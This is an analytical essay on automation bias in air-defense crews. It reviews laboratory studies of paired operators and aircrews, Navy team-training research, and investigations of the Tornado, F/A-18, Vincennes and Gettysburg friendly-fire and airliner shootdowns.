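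Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either kind of error. According to Skitka's report to NASA, individuals and pairs across the whole experiment missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 percent) and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives (54 percent).

The researchers also varied the instructions. They told one group that it could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that it must. They told a third group that it must check, and also explained automation bias and the two errors it causes. The first group followed an average of 3.84 wrong directives, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's result differed significantly from the others, so the explanation seems to have helped where the order alone did not. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no significant difference.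 Nothing the researchers tried reduced errors of omission.

Pairs and individuals may have differed in how prone they were to error, even though the experiment found no significant difference. If both members of a pair had missed events as often as students working alone, and independently of each other, the overall average of 1.85 misses would imply about 2.6 for individuals and 1.1 for pairs. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected such a large gap, so the lack of a significant difference is good evidence that the second student was not an independent check as good as the first. But if the second student had prevented a quarter of the misses, the experiment would more likely than not have failed to detect the effect.

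In the study, one student pressed all the buttons while the other did arithmetic, so it tested a distracted backup rather than joint decision-making. Some later writers draw a broader conclusion. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in personnel selection, describes the study as a test of joint decision-making and says that team decisions did not prove a suitable way to reduce automation bias. The distraction makes the study less relevant to a hiring panel and perhaps more relevant to a Patriot shelter, where soldiers say operators often have two jobs at once.

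### Professional aircrews

In 2001, Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published a parallel study of professional pilots, who flew a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in two-person crews. Automation bias persisted despite changes to the display and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. As Skitka points out, the study had no comparison group of pilots who flew alone. It shows that a crew of two professionals can make these errors, but not whether they make fewer than one professional would.

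The best predictors of the pilots' performance were their results on a separate control flight and the importance of the event. If crews monitor important things more closely, an air-defense crew should check a track it is about to fire on more carefully than one passing in the distance. That extra care might not be enough, because the simulated flights included a false warning of an engine fire, one of the most important events in a cockpit, and it misled professionals too.

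Two crews left that engine running, and both knew and reported that no other indicator showed a fire. In the earlier study of pilots flying alone, every pilot had shut the engine down. This difference suggests that a second pilot may sometimes help, but the two studies tested different pilots. Crew members also falsely remembered seeing confirming indications, as solo pilots had. When two operators agree about what was on a screen, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if they have discussed it.

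### Why the backup may fail

Two people who look at the same screen see the same wrong label and the same missing transponder reply, and they start from the same assumption. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on teams that operate ships remotely, lists biases of automated work, including relying too heavily on the first piece of information and favoring whatever supports existing assumptions. If an officer and an assistant both begin with "hostile", both may explain away the aircraft's position in a friendly corridor. A second officer would not necessarily prevent this, since Adelman found that the order of information affected pairs of Patriot officers too.

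Sharing a task can also make people try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. In a crew, each member may assume that another has checked the track. Even a diligent assistant with reports to send has good reason to leave identification to the officer.

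Other research suggests that the presence of other people can improve performance. Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that it strengthens whatever response is already dominant. On that theory, members of a crew that habitually checks labels might check more diligently when together, while those in a crew drilled to fire on what the screen shows might fire faster. The pairs experiment found no significant benefit or harm, although the two effects could have partly canceled out.

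Because of rank, a junior crew member may see contrary evidence and say nothing, or mention it so tentatively that the officer does not recognize it as an objection. After accidents in which crews were at fault, airlines developed crew resource management, training meant to ensure that a team uses all its resources. Shively, Lachter and colleagues write that this includes drawing on teammates' opinions. In *Human Error and Group Work*, the computer scientist Chris Johnson quotes research that found that the captains of more effective crews stated more of their plans aloud, asked for more information and used more of it in their decisions. A spoken plan gives a junior colleague something definite to object to. But captains who talk more may also be better captains in other ways, so teaching others to talk more might not produce the same results.

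Some evidence suggests that the officer will listen once someone does speak. Marchand and colleagues cite several studies in which people tended to trust a human adviser more than an automated one when they regarded both as experts. The pilots in their own study showed a similar preference. This preference would help a crew when a colleague correctly doubts the computer and hurt it when the colleague is wrong.

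A colleague might prevent an error just by pointing out the contrary evidence, without having to argue. In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students imagined flying an airplane whose computer told them to shut down one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how accurate the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more accurate. Skitka infers that people commit errors of commission mainly because they fail to check other sources, not because they see the contrary evidence and discount it.

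If Skitka is right, an assistant who reads out "he's in the corridor, and he's climbing" could prevent an error just by making the officer aware of the evidence. But the students had an exact accuracy figure for each source and unlimited time to think, and an officer has neither. In Manzey's experiments, some people looked directly at contrary evidence without taking it in. Hearing it from someone else might help such people more than another look at the screen, but the scenario experiment did not test that.

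### From a cockpit to a battery

The officer and assistant in a Patriot shelter resemble two airline pilots fairly closely, since they sit together, depend on the same automation and have unequal authority. But both pilots can fly the aircraft and they routinely exchange duties, whereas the assistant has a supporting role. An assistant with less training in identification may be less able to spot a wrong label, and a soldier may find it harder than a co-pilot to challenge a superior.

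The cockpit experiments have no real equivalent of the battalion, which is at a separate post and may be able to reach people who know which aircraft are flying. It could therefore be a much better check than a second person in the shelter, because it would not necessarily miss the same errors as the crew. If it has only the battery's track and label, however, its judgment is not independent, despite the distance between the two posts. The crew may take the battalion's silence as agreement while the battalion assumes that the crew has already checked.

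How the Army divides the work may add to this problem. Directors and their assistants use separate voice circuits, so an assistant preparing a shot may not hear the directors' doubts about the target. If automation also makes crew members interact less, as Hawley and colleagues warned, it could weaken the human backup that is supposed to catch its mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues note that Aegis ships put more people on the same problem. But a large team does not guarantee that someone will challenge a mistake effectively, and investigators cited a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the Gettysburg in 2024. Larger teams have more chances to catch an error, but each member can also more easily assume that someone else has checked.

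Time limits all these checks. A 30-second call to battalion is useful when the target is a slow aircraft but may take too long when it is a ballistic missile. In automatic mode, an assistant who has doubts must also get someone to halt the engagement before the system fires. In semi-automatic mode, the officer can wait for an answer before authorizing the engagement.

### The Navy's research after 1988

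The US Navy studied teams more like air-defense crews in a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which it began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Researchers had naval officers and teams work through simulated air-defense problems with ambiguous aircraft and heavy workloads. They measured the quality of decisions, communication and teamwork rather than how often teams adopted a computer's mistake, because automation bias was not the main subject.

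For training, the program's researchers divided teamwork into information exchange, communication, supporting behavior, and initiative and leadership. Supporting behavior, which includes correcting a teammate's errors and offering or asking for help, is closest to the backup an air-defense crew needs. Instructors used these categories to help teams review their performance after an exercise. Even a crew that had destroyed the right target could discover that nobody had questioned a doubtful label.

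In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty trained naval teams to recognize rising stress and change how they worked together, for example by passing on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams improved and outperformed a control group. In one version of the training, leaders also learned to give regular summaries of the situation. A summary lets the whole team notice that the leader has missed something, but it could also spread a wrong label to people who had not yet formed an opinion. We cannot tell from the overall improvement how often either happened.

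In *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?* (1999), Driskell, Salas and Johnston found that people under stress focused less on the team and more on themselves, and that this loss of perspective predicted worse team performance. An assistant under attack may therefore concentrate on the next switch action and stop watching for the officer's mistakes. Crew members who back each other up in a calm exercise may not do so in combat.

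In the program's most relevant work on doubting a track, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson taught naval officers to question their own assessments. The officers learned to build a story that explained an aircraft's behavior and then look for evidence that did not fit. In one exercise, they imagined that an infallible crystal ball had told them their assessment was wrong, and had to explain how that could be. Officers who received the training noticed more conflicting evidence and considered more alternative explanations.

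A Patriot crew could use the same exercise when the system labels an aircraft hostile, by asking why the aircraft would not be answering if it were friendly. This lets the assistant raise a doubt without accusing the officer of a mistake. But an officer who can think of more explanations is not necessarily better at choosing among them. A faulty transponder could explain silence from almost any aircraft, so the crew still has to judge how likely that explanation is and whether there is time to test it.

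### The missing crew experiment

The pairs experiment is a reason to explain automation bias to crews, and the Navy's research is a reason to train them to share information. Neither shows how many wrong labels a second air defender would catch. To find out, researchers could ask qualified operators to judge the same tracks alone and in crews, with and without the computer's labels. They could then pair the results of operators who worked alone and count how often both missed the same error.

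The imaginary pairs would show how many errors two people can catch without influencing each other. If real crews missed more errors than these pairs, working together must be making them worse at catching errors, perhaps because members check less or keep their doubts to themselves. If the imaginary pairs did little better than single operators, the operators would be missing the same errors for reasons that teamwork training could not fix. The crew would then need another person at the same display less than a different source of evidence, such as a battalion with access to flight plans.

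On some tracks, only the assistant should receive the evidence that contradicts the label. The researchers could then record whether the assistant noticed it, whether they told the officer and whether the officer acted on it. Repeating this after the officer and assistant swap roles would help show how much depends on rank and how much on the individuals. Other trials could give the evidence to battalion and measure how long it takes to reach the shelter.

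The experiment would need about 180 wrong labels in each condition to distinguish a 16 percent error rate from a 28 percent one, and more if each crew judged many of them. Most of the tracks should still carry correct labels, including some for missiles that the crew has only seconds to intercept.

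## What investigations of friendly-fire and airliner shootdowns show

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence about working air defenders comes from aircraft they have wrongly shot down. A shootdown is good evidence of automation bias only if the crew could have caught a computer error and no other cause explains the shot. Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the USS Vincennes shootdown of 1988 and the USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 meet these conditions to very different degrees.

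### The Tornado, March 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, and the track did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. They had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defense.

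The computer assigned the wrong symbol because its criteria were very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met those criteria as the aircraft began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board identified no evidence on the crew's own displays that contradicted the label. Better evidence existed elsewhere, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had no data link and could reach battalion only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

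The Tornado's transponder had passed a ground check, and the navigator had checked the switches, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The board also faulted the battery's IFF equipment, which could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes could have saved the Tornado only if its Mode 1 still worked, and a power failure affecting the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too.

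The crew's one available check was to wait. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The training also focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and did not teach crews to identify false alarms.

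That gap in training mattered because the label's reliability depended on how many such missiles Iraq was likely to fire. Suppose that coalition aircraft make 2,000 descents near Patriot batteries, that one in 200 has a silent transponder, and that a fifth of those match the computer's criteria. The computer will label two aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fires two real ones in the same period, half the labels will be right. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that it fires one, about one label in 20 will be right. These numbers are invented, but a crew trained on generic threats could not have known which case was closer to its own.

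US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board treated the transponder as one of several contributing factors, along with the computer's criteria, the rules, the crew's training and the battery's isolation.

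These factors are enough to explain why the crew fired. The crew relied on the computer, as the Army had taught them to, and a more skeptical crew might have waited or used the relay. But the lack of a transponder reply seemed to support the computer's label, so this was not a clear error of commission. The Tornado shootdown is therefore better evidence that the Army trusted the computer too much than that the crew disregarded what they could see.

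### The F/A-18 and the disputed reprimand

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system fired. Hawley reports that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Electromagnetic interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

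The director's main mistake was about what the system would do next, not whether the track was real. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Even someone who doubted the track might have given the same order, believing there would still be time to decide. Misunderstanding the operating mode is therefore enough to explain the launch without automation bias.

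Automation bias could have played a part after the launch, when it was still possible to stop the engagement. An Army board found that the evidence was sufficient to stop it and recommended that a general officer reprimand the director. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. He argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and he does not believe the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

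Hawley is right that the board members had an advantage over the director. They knew the track was false, so they knew which details mattered. But this does not prove that the evidence was too weak, and Hawley does not describe the evidence. Training may explain why the director did not act on it, but cannot show how clear it was.

The Army could have tested the board's finding by showing the recorded displays, mixed with recordings of real ballistic missiles, to qualified directors who did not know the outcome. If most of them had stopped the engagement of the false track and let the others continue, that would have shown that the displays gave enough evidence to tell the false track from a real missile. If they could not tell the recordings apart, that would have shown that Hawley was right. Even if most directors had made the right decisions, the reprimand could still have been unfair,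 because they would have had time to study the recordings, unlike a director who has just seen a launcher fire unexpectedly.

After these losses, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, but if they had, the units might have let one through because their superiors no longer trusted the system.

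### What Aegis displayed aboard the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, which was carrying some 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents the findings of the inquiry, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its own data and the buttons its operators pressed, so investigators could compare what the consoles showed with what the crew reported and remembered.

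| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6,160 feet and climbing, with a civilian-type IFF code | A military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 20 | About 10,000 feet and climbing | Altitude starting to fall |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10, as the first missile left | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

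Aegis therefore had the correct altitude throughout. It also could not have misidentified the airliner as a fighter, because it could not identify types of aircraft. The radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. An operator had manually entered the "F-14" label that appeared on one of the large screens in the combat information center.

The label came from a reading on a separate IFF indicator. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on a console as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the indicator kept querying the area at the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor attributed the code to the airliner and announced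 a possible F-14.

This part of the case somewhat resembles an error of commission. The crew accepted the indicator's reading although the main system showed only the civilian-type code, and one coordinator who queried the aircraft again got only that code. But the contrary evidence was weak, because military aircraft can send the same type of code, and the indicator had correctly read a different aircraft. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the indicator's query follow the selected track, which would have removed this source of error whatever the operators' attitude to automation.

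The altitude reports are harder to explain. As the airliner came within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator began telling everyone on the circuit that it was descending, although the coordinator's own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without looking at the readout on the console in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

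The adviser skipped the raw data, as the attentional model predicts busy people will, but relied on a colleague's word rather than a computer's output. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the Aegis system.

Later accounts disagree about how the altitude error began. Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort evidence to fit it. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or read out falling ranges that others took for altitudes. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the US Navy, attributes the error to a reused track number. Flight 655 had started as track 4474 and later became track 4131, and the computer gave the old number to a US Navy jet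 descending toward a carrier far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

The 1988 report contains some support for this. According to its timeline, someone at one console selected track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. That aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported for its target. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had the same track number at the same time, but this does not rule out the reuse of an old number.

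If Cox is right, a confusing computer feature contributed to the error. But one mistaken query cannot easily explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent, and it does not explain why the adviser did not look at the readout.

It is also uncertain whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the aircraft. During that time the ship was also fighting the gunboats, one of its guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots sent loose equipment flying. The captain did respond to some contrary evidence. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. When an officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment.

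The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this information alone would have been decisive. The aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and had not answered warnings, and Crowe argued that it could have attacked from its true altitude. He also noted that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

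The displays made checking harder. The large screens that the captain and senior officers used could not show altitude as it changed, so anyone who wanted it had to look at a smaller readout. Crowe and Fogarty both recommended adding changing altitude to the large screens. That would help a crew equally whether or not it trusts its computer.

The closest thing to excessive trust in Aegis may have occurred on another ship, the frigate USS Sides, which was also tracking Flight 655. According to Cox, its captain judged the aircraft to be an airliner but assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass on his assessment. The U.S. Department of Defense report is less specific. It records that he judged the aircraft not to be a threat, partly because of its path relative to his own ship, and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying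 pilgrims, but the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing it.

### The Gettysburg and the silent IFF

The Gettysburg also fired on aircraft that its computer had not identified as hostile. On December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser was defending the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had responded to American strikes with drones and missiles. As US Navy Super Hornets returned to the carrier, the cruiser's team mistook two of them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile narrowly missed the second jet. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the ship tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

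The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" contacts, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship's IFF system had malfunctioned, the crew had to reduce radar coverage for a helicopter landing, and a radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. Link 16, the data network the ships and jets used to share their positions, had been unreliable too. Marine Corps Times reports that it had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

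The team was also changing shifts at about this time. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that the IFF system had stopped working. A crew unaware of the outage could mistake missing IFF data for evidence of an attack.

Suppose that a returning track is 20 times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile, and that a working IFF system gets a reply from 98 percent of friendly jets and never from a missile. If the system is working, a track that doesn't reply has a 71 percent chance of being a missile. If the system is broken, the lack of a reply doesn't help tell the two apart, and the chance is still about 5 percent. The screen looks the same either way, so a team that wrongly believes its IFF is working can reason correctly and still make the disastrous mistake of identifying a friendly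 jet as a missile.

Marine Corps Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, almost anything still approaching would have been suspicious, even without an IFF query. This belief and the unreported IFF failure could together explain the shots even if the crew had no general tendency to defer to computers.

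The investigators nevertheless thought the error was avoidable. They cited "multiple data points" that should have shown that the jets were friendly (Washington Times, 2025), and found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident (Task & Purpose). If the cruiser's own team saw those data points and discounted them because of the missing IFF reply, this was automation bias. But if the information was on another ship, or appeared on a console and nobody relayed it, the main failure was in communication.

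There is some evidence of excessive trust in technology. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. That is the reporter's paraphrase. The official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), instead emphasizes a lack of joint training, forceful backup on the cruiser and cohesion across the strike group. It does not mention reliance on technology, although poor training and weak backup could both have let such reliance go unchallenged.

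The training had been very limited. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and an earlier group exercise had shrunk from ten days to two. The cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning that night's strikes, and members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would return. Someone who knows the schedule can question an "unknown" label without relying on the ship's sensors.

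The equipment also had problems. The Aviationist describes an IFF malfunction, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that no mechanical failures contributed to the event. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem involved Aegis software across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies. According to TWZ, several watchstanders told investigators that the ship's IFF had failed frequently.

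This case is hard to explain with the attentional model, because the earlier failures had given the crew plenty of reason to doubt their IFF, yet the team on watch assumed it was working. A crew can know that its equipment is prone to failure without knowing that it has failed now. An accurate handover may therefore help a team that has just come on watch more than a reminder to be skeptical would.

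Marine Corps Times quotes the investigation's finding that a "battle watch captain", apparently on the strike group's staff, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for "almost five minutes" after the first report of an engagement. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so for most of the five minutes, an order would have come too late to prevent either shot. A very quick order might have prevented the second, and the investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped it. The delay shows how slowly the staff reacted once they had reason to suspect friendly fire, but not how long the cruiser's team had to identify the jets or why they made their original mistake.

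### Why the cases are hard to count

In both Patriot cases, the computer reported a missile that was not there. In both Aegis cases, people supplied the hostile identity themselves.

| Case | Source of the wrong identity | Evidence against it | Time available | Other causes that could suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The computer's classification | None identified on the crew's displays | About one minute | Broad criteria, a silent transponder and permissive rules |
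| F/A-18 | A false track | Disputed | Disputed after launch | A misunderstood operating mode |
| Vincennes | A misattributed IFF code and false altitude reports | Correct altitude on the consoles | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | Unchecked reports from colleagues during a battle |
| Gettysburg | The team's reading of "unknown" tracks | Several signs that the jets were friendly | Enough, according to investigators | An unreported IFF failure and a belief that all aircraft had landed |

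None of the four incidents clearly shows operators following the computer despite good evidence that it was wrong. The Gettysburg case may, depending on what the ship's team had seen. The Vincennes case clearly does not, at least regarding altitude. But incident reviews are also a poor way to find such examples, because investigators mainly want to establish responsibility and prevent a recurrence.

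Whether an inquiry blames an officer is a poor guide to whether the officer was biased, because the Navy's two investigations judged their captains by different standards. Fogarty found that the captain of the Vincennes had acted prudently given the information he used. The investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown found that its captain's decision was wrong given the "totality of information available". The captain of the Vincennes would have fared worse by that standard, because his own ship's computer showed the airliner climbing. If investigators had considered only what the captain of the Gettysburg believed at the time, he might have fared better.

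Hindsight affects witnesses as well as investigators. After the Vincennes shootdown, one crew member remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. Fogarty found that this was its altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell toward the sea. The crew member had remembered a real reading but placed it too early. Without the Aegis recordings, several consistent recollections of a low, descending aircraft might have convinced the inquiry that the computer had shown one.

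Redaction can hide the details needed to tell automation bias from other causes. One release of the Fogarty report omits the instruction behind the airliner's first label, "unknown, assumed enemy". Another release from the U.S. Department of Defense shows that standing guidance applied this label to all tracks originating in Iran. The first suspicion of Flight 655 therefore came from a rule, but a reader of the redacted version could easily attribute it to the operator or the computer. The fuller release also mentions a possible early identification by the ship's signals-intelligence team, which denied making one.

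The Gettysburg investigation raises the same difficulty. Breaking Defense describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four reports the Navy released together. Even with a general finding of "over reliance," a reader would need to know what each person saw and when to judge whether the team relied too much on technology.

The most serious limitation is that inquiries do not count the wrong labels that crews noticed and rejected. Suppose Patriot computers wrongly identified four friendly aircraft or false tracks as missiles during the 2003 campaign, and crews fired because of two of these errors. The crews would have missed half the errors. If there were 200 such errors and crews still fired because of only two, they would have missed 1 percent. The two losses would look the same in either case, so nobody could work out the failure rate from them.

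Even a complete count of these mistakes would not show how many the computer caused, because it would include no comparison with crews working without the labels. The third aircraft that the Gettysburg tracked may be an example of the missing evidence. If somebody recognized it as friendly in time, the reason would be as informative as the reasons for the two shots, but accounts of the investigation mention the aircraft only in passing.

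The United States also lost jets over Kuwait and near the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. These losses should not count as evidence for or against automation bias until investigators establish what caused each one and, if an air-defense crew was responsible, what its displays showed. Early official accounts can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first account of Flight 655 with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, but it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.
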